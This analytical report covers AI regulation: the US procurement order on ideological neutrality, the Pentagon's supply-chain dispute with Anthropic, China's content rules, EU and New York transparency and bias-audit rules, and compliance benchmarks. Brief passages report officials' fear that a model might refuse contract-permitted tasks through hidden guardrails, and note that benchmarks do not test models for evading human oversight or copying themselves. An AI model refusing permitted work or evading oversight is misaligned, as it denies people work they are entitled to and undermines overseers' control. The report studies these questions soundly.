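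The White House's AI Action Plan, released the same day as the order, also recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework currently advises organisations to prioritise DEI in the workforce that manages AI risks. NIST is revising the framework and could delete that advice while keeping fairness among its characteristics of trustworthy AI.

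The framework is voluntary, so companies could legally continue to consider misinformation, but it can still have legal effects through other rules. Texas, for example, gives companies a defence under its AI law if they substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI. If NIST drops a topic, a company that relies on such a defence has less reason to work on it. Supporters of the change can argue that a technical guide should never have taken positions on political subjects. That argument is fair for hiring policy but less convincing for misinformation, since a model that invents facts would also violate the order's truth-seeking principle.

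### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The budget office asks vendors for their acceptable use policies, but it doesn't say what happens if an agency objects to one. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, objected to Anthropic's. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), which reproduces a court order, the Department began using the company's Claude models in military operations in 2024.

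Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its history of the dispute from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". In February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the Department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. The Department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

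The Department wanted Congress and the courts, rather than a supplier, to set the limits on military AI. According to Lawfare's summary of the government's case, officials also feared that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products to apply its "private view of morality", and that these guardrails might endanger soldiers and civilians. Anthropic answered that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

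Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the Department had used two different laws against it, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August, finding that the Department had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. Days before acting against Anthropic, Hegseth had proposed invoking a law that would have treated it as essential to national security, and the Department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

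The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department of War on 25 September. The majority thought the Department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). When the court refused in April to suspend the supply chain risk designation, it contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial control over military purchasing in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

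The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any developer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wants, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks are equally true of models from companies that accept every lawful use. The Department can reply that Anthropic's refusal gave it a particular reason for distrust, but because the refusal was public and in writing, it is weak evidence that the company would hide other limits in its software.

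On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). A win may come too late to save Anthropic's place in the Department's systems. Vincent reported in September that the Department was about to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

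### The two systems compared

The Chinese rules and the American purchasing rule differ on almost every practical point:

| | China's generative AI rules | US order and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Providers of services to the public in mainland China, and their users | Vendors of language models to federal agencies |
| Subject of the rule | 31 risks, eight of them under core socialist values | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
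| Evidence | Test scores, keywords and samples of training data | Documents and users' reports, plus bias tests if an agency asks for them |
| Pass mark | 90% for answers, 95% and 5% for refusals | None |
| Who tests | The provider or a hired tester, before the regulator reviews the filing | Mostly the vendor, whose results the agency may review |
| Penalty | A warning, a correction order or suspension, with fines under other laws | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |

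Suppose a company wanted to sell one model in both markets, and a user asked the model about the famine. The American principle of truth-seeking requires historical accuracy, so the model should explain how government policy contributed, even if this reflects badly on China. Under the Chinese standard, the same explanation may count as harm to the national image. The company would probably need two versions, and an American agency could ask it to disclose what it had changed in the Chinese version.

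China's rules are easier to check, but that doesn't make them better. Regulators can use a precise test to enforce bad values as well as good ones, and more thoroughly than with a vague test. The American rule leaves much more to officials' discretion, but a company that dislikes it can still sell to everyone except the federal government.

### The charge of censorship

China presents its standard as a safety baseline. The introduction says that generative AI has created many new cybersecurity risks, and the standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion. A defender might add that every country restricts some content. Of the 31 risks, 23 have nothing to do with core socialist values, and many governments would agree that a chatbot shouldn't defame people or leak their personal data. Even the eight risks tied to those values include terrorism and ethnic hatred.

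This defence works for those entries but not for the political ones. CSET concludes that the standards as a whole reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The entry on the national image supports this, since it has no exception for true statements. That entry is censorship, even if the rest of the standard is sensible, because it makes providers suppress true answers without anyone first showing that this is necessary, as human rights law requires.

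The limit on unnecessary refusals is a better reply, because it may let people in China get answers to many questions that a nervous company would otherwise have blocked. But the answers are no freer, since each one must still avoid the same eight kinds of content.

### Whether anyone can define neutrality

After Trump signed the American order, Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) reported that experts were asking how the government would put it into practice. One difficulty is that the order's two principles, truth-seeking and neutrality, can conflict. The order counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. Social scientists study unconscious bias and disagree about how to measure it and how much it affects behaviour. Under the truth-seeking principle, an official who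 asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring should get an account of that evidence. But a vendor who reads the definition of DEI literally might worry that this answer breaks the neutrality principle.

The budget office's prompt pairs avoid this problem for some requests. If a model will write a speech for one party but not for the other, a tester can show that it treats them differently without deciding which party is right. The method works badly for factual claims, because a model that gives equal support to "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines don't cause autism" would pass the test even though the first claim is false.

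The administration can reasonably reply that the order doesn't demand perfect neutrality. It forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, and it directs the budget office to allow for technical limitations. But intention is hard to establish from a model's answers. A developer that trains a model to avoid insulting people has made a deliberate choice, and the two sides dispute whether that choice is partisan.

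A narrower rule that required accuracy and equal treatment of matching requests would be easier to apply, and it would catch two of the order's examples without a list of suspect ideas. The picture of a Viking of the wrong race was inaccurate, so a truth-seeking requirement alone would cover it. The model that celebrated every race but one treated matching requests differently, which a pair of prompts differing only in race would have revealed. The "misgendering" answer is harder because it expresses a moral judgment that some people might sincerely hold. A user could reasonably want the model to set out the competing views, but a purchasing officer would struggle to write a test for that.

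### The limits on a government as a buyer

In the United States, a law that copied China's Article 4 would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, which prevents the government from dictating what private companies may publish. The administration relies on a distinction between regulating AI and buying it. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. An agency that wants an even-handed research assistant can surely ask for one, just as it can tell the speechwriters it hires what to write.

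That argument is strong as long as the condition affects only what the agency buys. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but couldn't use it to control what the groups said outside the programme. By analogy, an agency may require a neutral system prompt in the chatbot its own staff use, but may not tell the vendor what the vendor's public chatbot should say.

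The wording of the order makes that boundary harder to maintain. It directs agencies to buy models "developed" according to the two principles, and training a separate model for the government, like training one for each country, is expensive. If a vendor changes its model's training to keep federal contracts, the change affects everyone who uses the model. Some experts told Route Fifty that the order could chill free speech, which would probably happen through companies' caution rather than any direct command.

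The Anthropic dispute is about what a buyer may do after a vendor refuses its terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. This is a good reason for the Department to buy from someone else. It doesn't explain why the Department also had to stop its other contractors from using Claude in their work for it, unless Claude really was a security threat. If officials can label a company a security threat because it refused a contract term, other vendors will find it much riskier to refuse terms, including those about what their models may say.

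## Transparency and bias-audit rules in practice

The American neutrality rule relies mostly on documents that vendors provide, and many other AI rules also depend on disclosure. Transparency looks easier to specify than fairness because an inspector can check whether a document exists, but legislators still have to decide what companies must disclose, to whom, and for what use. A rejected job applicant wants to know the reason for the rejection and whether it is worth complaining, while a regulator looking for faults needs test records that most applicants couldn't interpret.

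### Four kinds of transparency

The AI Act covers four kinds of disclosure in separate articles:

| Kind | For whom | Articles | What would count as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | People who talk to a chatbot, or about whom a high-risk system helps to decide | 50(1), 26(11) | A clear message, which for a chatbot must come no later than the first interaction |
| Documentation | Regulators and deployers | 11 to 13 | A technical file before the system goes on sale, automatic logs, and instructions that state its accuracy and known risks |
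| Explanation of a single decision | The person affected | 86 | A clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Labelling of AI-made content | Anyone who sees or hears it | 50(2), 50(4) | A mark that software can detect and, for deepfakes, a disclosure that people can notice |

An inspector can check a notice quickly, but people learn very little from it. An employer could state on every vacancy that it uses AI to assess applications, however well or badly the software works. A technical file contains far more information, but even if every section is filled in, a regulator still has to test whether the contents are true.

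A mark labeling an image may disappear when someone crops the image or takes a screenshot of it. Article 50 requires marks to be robust "as far as this is technically feasible" but doesn't say what share of them must survive.

Explanations are the hardest to specify, because whether one is meaningful depends on the reader. The EU's Court of Justice has had to decide what counts as meaningful under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

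### What a person refused credit must be told

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had a particular reason to ask how the company had reached its result.

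An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give a woman "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least a proper reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing the ruling then asked the EU Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held (case C-203/22) that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

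Suppose a scorer gives a customer 55 points and the operator requires 60. A letter stating only the score would fail the court's test, but it would probably pass if it also listed the data used, explained how the data affected the score, and said that she would have scored 63 without a late phone bill from 2022. She could then check whether the bill was hers.

Scoring companies sell their assessments, so they have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret. They mostly can, because they must explain the algorithm but need not disclose it, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* says. If a company believes that even the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. A member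 state can't replace this weighing with a law under which trade secrets normally prevail.

This arrangement stops a company from deciding for itself that its secrets matter more than the customer's rights. It doesn't provide a formula for weighing one against the other, so authorities could reach different results on similar facts.

The GDPR right to an explanation mainly covers automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to some decisions that a human makes based on a high-risk system's output. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so the 2025 ruling will probably remain the main guide for automated credit scoring.

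### How New York calculates bias

Most field evidence on transparency rules comes from New York City's Local Law 144. It took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion. Every year an independent auditor must compare the tool's results by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

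The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, calculated as in the federal four-fifths rule by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool forwards 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. Unlike the federal rule, the city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law.

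When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap in selection rates. Suppose 600 white and 400 Black people apply for a job, and 310 of the white applicants and 190 of the Black applicants score above the median. The rates are 51.7% and 47.5%, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, and 75 of them are white, the interview rates are 12.5% and 6.25%. The ratio of interview rates, which is the one that matters to applicants, is 0.5, but the published audit will show 0.92.

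### The search for published audits

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports what they found:

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vacancies in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such vacancies | 124 | 4 | 1 |
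| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the wider job market.

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a public audit might not use such a tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might never have heard of the law. It might also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. An outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others had to. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

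The law's definition of a covered tool makes this worse. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy identical software, and only the one that said it gave the score the most weight would need an audit. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

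Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Fines under the law can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

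Selective publication could easily produce such a pattern. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools, and half of them get a ratio below 0.8. If 20 employers with good results publish their audits and only one with bad results does, 20 of the 21 published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8. The researchers couldn't prove that this happened in New York, but they considered it more likely than almost every employer having a fair tool.

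If the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdraws its part of the Uniform Guidelines as planned, a ratio below 0.8 will carry less risk of federal action. Employers would then have less reason to hide a bad audit or to fix the tool.

### What the audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 44 reports covering 116 audits published by November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be reconciled with the Cornell figures because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. The nine low ratios in that earlier study could have come from nine of its 13 separate reports. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

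The published ratios are also less certain than they appear. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a group's selection rate. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and the race or sex of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

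In the earlier example, suppose another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 210/600, or 35%. If it forwarded them all, the rate would be 310/600, or about 52%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the women's true ratio could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.03, although the audit would report 0.84.

On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants are instead split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure is 28%. Even that is a lot of uncertainty for a document that an employer may present as proof of fairness.

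The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which mostly affects Indigenous applicants. This avoids unreliable ratios, but it also lets an employer publish a complete audit without revealing anything about how its tool treats those applicants.

Auditors may also use artificial "test data" if there isn't enough real data. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would tend to produce similar scores for every group, whatever the real tool did. Employers can pool their data, so one company's audit may cover few or none of its own applicants.

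Stricter auditing would help, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave important choices to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. New York specified the ratio in some detail but left much of the evidence behind it unspecified. Even the ratio caused confusion. It compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed one, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above one.

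### How the city enforced its law

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, its chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer instead. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants were satisfied.

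The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence. Timko and Schmidt note that the 32 names came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department's review therefore left out employers that had published nothing.

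The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. *Null Compliance* weakens the first point, because an employer's silence doesn't show whether it obeyed the law. The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and promised better reviews. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, the change most likely to catch an employer that hides an audit. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from it.

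The department has since gained money, staff and a research division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The city has a similar difficulty with its own software, since it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. In August, City & State (2026) covered another report by the comptroller, which examined this reliance.

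### Colorado's stronger law and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 law would have gone beyond disclosure by requiring both developers and deployers of high-risk AI to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. New York's law places duties only on employers and employment agencies, although most employers rent their tools from vendors who control the model and its training data.

Colorado has since repealed that law. Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, describes a narrower replacement that refers to "automated decision-making technology" instead of high-risk systems and avoids mentioning discrimination. Observers have linked the change to industry complaints and to a federal executive order that threatened to withhold some funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

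Companies had reason to worry about the original law, since a duty to prevent discrimination is hard to follow when accepted measures of discrimination conflict. Removing the word "discrimination" simplifies the law but doesn't settle what a fair decision is. Someone who suspects discrimination will presumably have to rely on older civil rights law, and the state has lost a chance to test whether a duty to prevent discrimination works better than a duty to publish information.

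### Scoring the companies that build the models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies that build large AI models voluntarily disclose. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton designed it around 100 aspects of transparency, from how a company builds a model to how people use it. The first edition covered 10 companies, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

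The average rose by 21 points in the next edition, which suggested that public scoring could push companies to disclose more. It then fell significantly, to 40 for the 13 companies in the December 2025 edition, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The companies scored have changed between editions, so the averages don't track a fixed group. But the low scores of xAI and Midjourney, at 14 points each, don't fully explain the decline, because the 2025 average would still be only about 45 without them.

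Companies that sell to other businesses scored much better. On questions about what goes into building a model, these four companies earned about five times as many points as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This is possibly because a bank can refuse to sign a contract until it sees the documents, while someone who uses a free chatbot has no such power. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that the major companies in the middle of the ranking want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very high one.

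The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company that disclosed serious risks could outscore one that had reduced such risks but published nothing. The scores also depend partly on the companies' own accounts. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven of the 13 companies as having submitted reports on their own models, and the index team prepared the other six reports. Asking companies to report is a sensible way to collect information that outsiders can't get, but it favours those willing to do so.

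### Whether disclosure earns trust

Disclosure can help people judge whether a system deserves trust only if good and bad systems produce different disclosures and readers can tell them apart. New York's audits meet neither condition well. Employers with bad results can withhold them, and the Cornell students often found no audit after clicking through an average of 19 pages. None of the reports they did find explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

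Industry staff have doubts too. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people who work with AI in Ireland and the United Kingdom. Two said that transparency can increase trust in decisions, but ten complained that they had to trust other companies to comply without seeing evidence. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common these views are. Still, the interviews suggest why a certificate might not reassure a buyer who knows how companies obtain one.

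There is some evidence that disclosure rules change what companies do. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. The researchers think the law may have its greatest effect by making employers measure their results and ask whether they need the tools. If so, disclosure could improve hiring even if applicants don't read the audits.

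One objection is that such rules mostly produce paperwork. An audit of random numbers costs money and protects nobody, and a favourable summary may reassure applicants who should be suspicious. The objection is convincing for much of what New York employers published. It is weaker against the Austrian ruling, because a customer who receives an explanation of one decision can use it to find and correct a mistake.

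Neither side can show how Local Law 144 affected discrimination, because the studies have no comparison group. If the published ratios improved from one year to the next, the tools might have become fairer, or employers with bad results might have stopped publishing. When an employer drops its software, applicants face human recruiters instead, and nobody has to publish an audit of their decisions. Applicants who are offered a human review therefore can't tell whether it would help them.

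A better study would send matched CVs to employers in New York and in a similar city without such a law, both before and after the law took effect. If callbacks for Black applicants rose by four percentage points in New York and three in the other city, only the extra point could be evidence that the law worked. *Null Compliance* cites a related field experiment in which Andreas Leibbrandt and John List found that equal-opportunity statements in job advertisements can discourage minority applicants, an effect that counting the statements would not have revealed.

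New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Separating the tools' effects from those of ordinary management would require data from comparable workplaces that don't use the tools.

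## Testing models for legal compliance and for values

New York's auditors study how a tool affected real applicants, but testers can ask a language model the same questions thousands of times before anyone relies on its answers. A benchmark is a set of such questions and a method for scoring the replies. Benchmarks produce the numbers that many AI rules lack, but someone still has to show that those numbers measure what the law requires.

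### From the AI Act to a score

An early attempt to do this for the AI Act came from Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They started from six of the principles that the Act's Recital 27 takes from the 2019 expert guidelines, derived technical requirements from them, and looked for existing benchmarks to match. Every test gives a score from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Each match between a requirement and a test has a weak link:

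| Requirement | Test | Weak link |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are talking to AI | 74 scenarios in which the model must deny being human | A notice on the screen may satisfy the law whatever the model replies |
| Avoid discrimination | One test checks whether guesses about people's income depend on their sex | Few companies use a chatbot to guess incomes |
| Protect privacy | Testers try to extract personal details, such as an email address | Testers rarely know what was in the training data, so they guess which details to try |
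| Let users interpret the output | Testers compare the model's confidence with how often it is right | A model can judge its own accuracy well without anyone knowing how it reached an answer |

Some requirements, including explainability, had no usable test. The team also found that human oversight, the first principle, sets no technical requirement for the model itself, because it depends on how people deploy the model.

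The team tested 12 models, all now obsolete. Every model scored 1 for privacy, which reflects the test more than the models. Every model scored 0 for traceability because none put a detectable watermark in its text.

The overall scores ran from 0.72 to 0.84, but they depend on the averaging method. Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.84 for avoiding stereotypes and only 0.37 for avoiding discrimination, which average to an unremarkable 0.60. Yi-34B leads Mixtral-8x7B by 0.75 to 0.74 when scores are averaged across principles, but Mixtral leads by 0.69 to 0.68 when they are averaged across the technical requirements. Guldimann and colleagues use equal weights because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the principles or the requirements should count equally.

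They also warn that nobody can judge compliance from these scores until there are standards for doing so. They did conclude, without needing a benchmark, that none of the 12 models complied, mainly because the developers had published too little about their training.

### How a bank uses the scores

The French bank BNP Paribas now uses a dashboard based on COMPL-AI when its staff review language models. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe how it works. It can score 12 of COMPL-AI's 18 requirements, and it combines four of them into a "Trust Factor" out of 100. In a trial with four small models, the results were:

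| | Weight | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attacks | 35% | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Avoiding toxic content | 25% | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.596 |
| Privacy | 20% | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Robustness | 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trust Factor | | 66.4 | 58.9 | 66.4 | 67.0 |

The privacy scores are identical because that test scans a set of invented bank documents and doesn't evaluate the model. The robustness scores are identical because the bank's set-up couldn't run the full test, so the software used a cruder one. Together these two rows give every model 34.6 points. Mistral, the winner, earned only 32.4 of the 60 points that depended on the model.

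All four models were rated orange because a green rating requires 70 points. Three of them would have been green if the threshold were 65. Quériaux and colleagues call the thresholds "policy choices" and say that they don't come from the Act. The dashboard also marks the cruder test as a substitute, but a reviewer has to open the details to see this because the headline figure doesn't show it.

A score may also be based on very few replies. In one review at the bank, a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI turned out to come from only ten. If each reply was marked pass or fail, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.76, which overlaps all three of the dashboard's bands.

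Ten employees, nearly all of them AI researchers, read one set of results both on the dashboard and in the raw files. They answered 70% of factual questions correctly with the dashboard and 45% with the raw files. But only three could work out from the dashboard how many benchmarks had been run, compared with seven from the raw files. That difference could be chance in such a small group, but it would be a drawback if a clearer display made it harder to notice how little evidence there was.

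### Models that judge the paperwork

Compliance assessors mostly read documents, which language models can also do. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models assess compliance with the AI Act. Companies rarely publish their technical files, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts from files for imaginary high-risk systems, with uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the Act, and the researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards some breach. Three people with legal training then rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and ten models did the same.

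The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini was much too generous, rating 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts on the other measures.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but better models will not fix the test's main weakness, which is its answer key. Agreement among the experts was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Three experts rated one credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that also rated it 5 got full marks, even though one expert thought the system very unlikely to comply. No court had yet interpreted the relevant articles, so nobody could say which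 rating was right.

A model that reads only the documents can't test whether they are true, and Marino and colleagues warn that developers could tailor the documents to get a favorable assessment from the model.

A more modest use is to ask a chatbot what the Act says. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 open-ended questions about the Act to three general-purpose assistants and five built for the task. In some rounds, a simulated user disputed the answers. They found that building an assistant for regulatory work didn't guarantee better results, so a company that buys one should test it before relying on it.

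### Risks that the usual benchmarks miss

The Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models come with a code of practice, which lists capabilities and tendencies that developers should assess, including helping with cyberattacks, evading human oversight and discriminating. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that list common benchmarks cover. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label what each of 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks tested, after checking its labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

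| What the code lists | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Doing AI research | 0 |

Even the categories with many questions are weaker tests than their size suggests. Most of the questions under "making things up" come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and any wrong answer counts as an invention, although a student can get a chemistry question wrong without making anything up. The 813 questions on whether models act against human intentions mostly test knowledge of ethical theory, which a model could know well and still behave badly.

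Prandi and colleagues then grouped the listed items into four large risks and calculated that 88% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, counting every question about invention and bias as relevant. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test manipulation itself.

The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. The researchers' survey of what the big developers use includes SecureBio, a biological test that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used but that isn't among the six. The researchers also left out coding tests, which might reveal something about a model's ability to do AI research. So the study shows that a developer can't meet the code by pointing to high scores on famous benchmarks, but not that nobody tests for these dangers.

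The number of questions in a test is a crude measure of its coverage. A regulator could learn more about oversight from one long exercise in which a model works unsupervised and has a chance to hide something than from 10,000 multiple-choice questions.

### Whose opinions a model gives

Compliance tests start from a legal text, but researchers testing whether a model reflects a country's values need something else to compare it with. An opinion survey is an obvious candidate. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) does this with GlobalOpinionQA, which compares models' answers with those that people in different countries gave to the same questions.

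Suppose a survey asks whether the state should punish insults to religion. In country A, 60% say yes, and in country B, 30% do. A model is asked the same question many times, and 55% of its answers are yes. That share is five points from A's and 25 from B's, so on this question the model is closer to A.

The comparison is weak evidence that the model has A's values, because a model that tossed a coin would also be closer to A, at ten points away against 20 for B. A close match also might not be what A's citizens want from a chatbot. Many people on both sides would presumably prefer one that explains the arguments to one that repeats their own opinion 60% of the time. The comparison is more useful for finding gaps. If a model sold in B consistently gave A's answers, B's government would have a reason to ask why.

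The language of the question also matters, as shown by the Russian models that refused more political questions in Russian. To separate the effect of language from that of the developer's country, a tester has to vary both. For example, a Chinese model might praise a certain Chinese official in 80% of its answers in Chinese and 60% in English, while an American model might do so in 50% and 30%. Switching language changes the result by 20 points for either model, and switching models changes it by 30 points in either language. A tester who compared only the Chinese model in Chinese with the American model in English would find a 50-point gap and might attribute all of it to the developer.

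Even the 30 points wouldn't show the developer's motive. The developer might have intended the praise, trained the model on flattering newspapers, or tuned it to pass China's official question banks.

The results of political slant tests also depend on who picks the questions. When a developer runs the prompt pairs that American agencies may request, it can choose topics on which its model already treats both sides alike. A government testing a foreign rival's model for propaganda can choose only claims that the rival state promotes. Such a test could be accurate and still miss the home country's myths. The obvious precaution is to test both countries' models on both countries' claims and publish the questions.

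### When answers change with the wording

The most damaging objection to all these tests is that a model may change its answer when the tester rewords the question, reorders the options, or requires it to choose one. A result that depends on such details is a poor guide to what the model will tell users.

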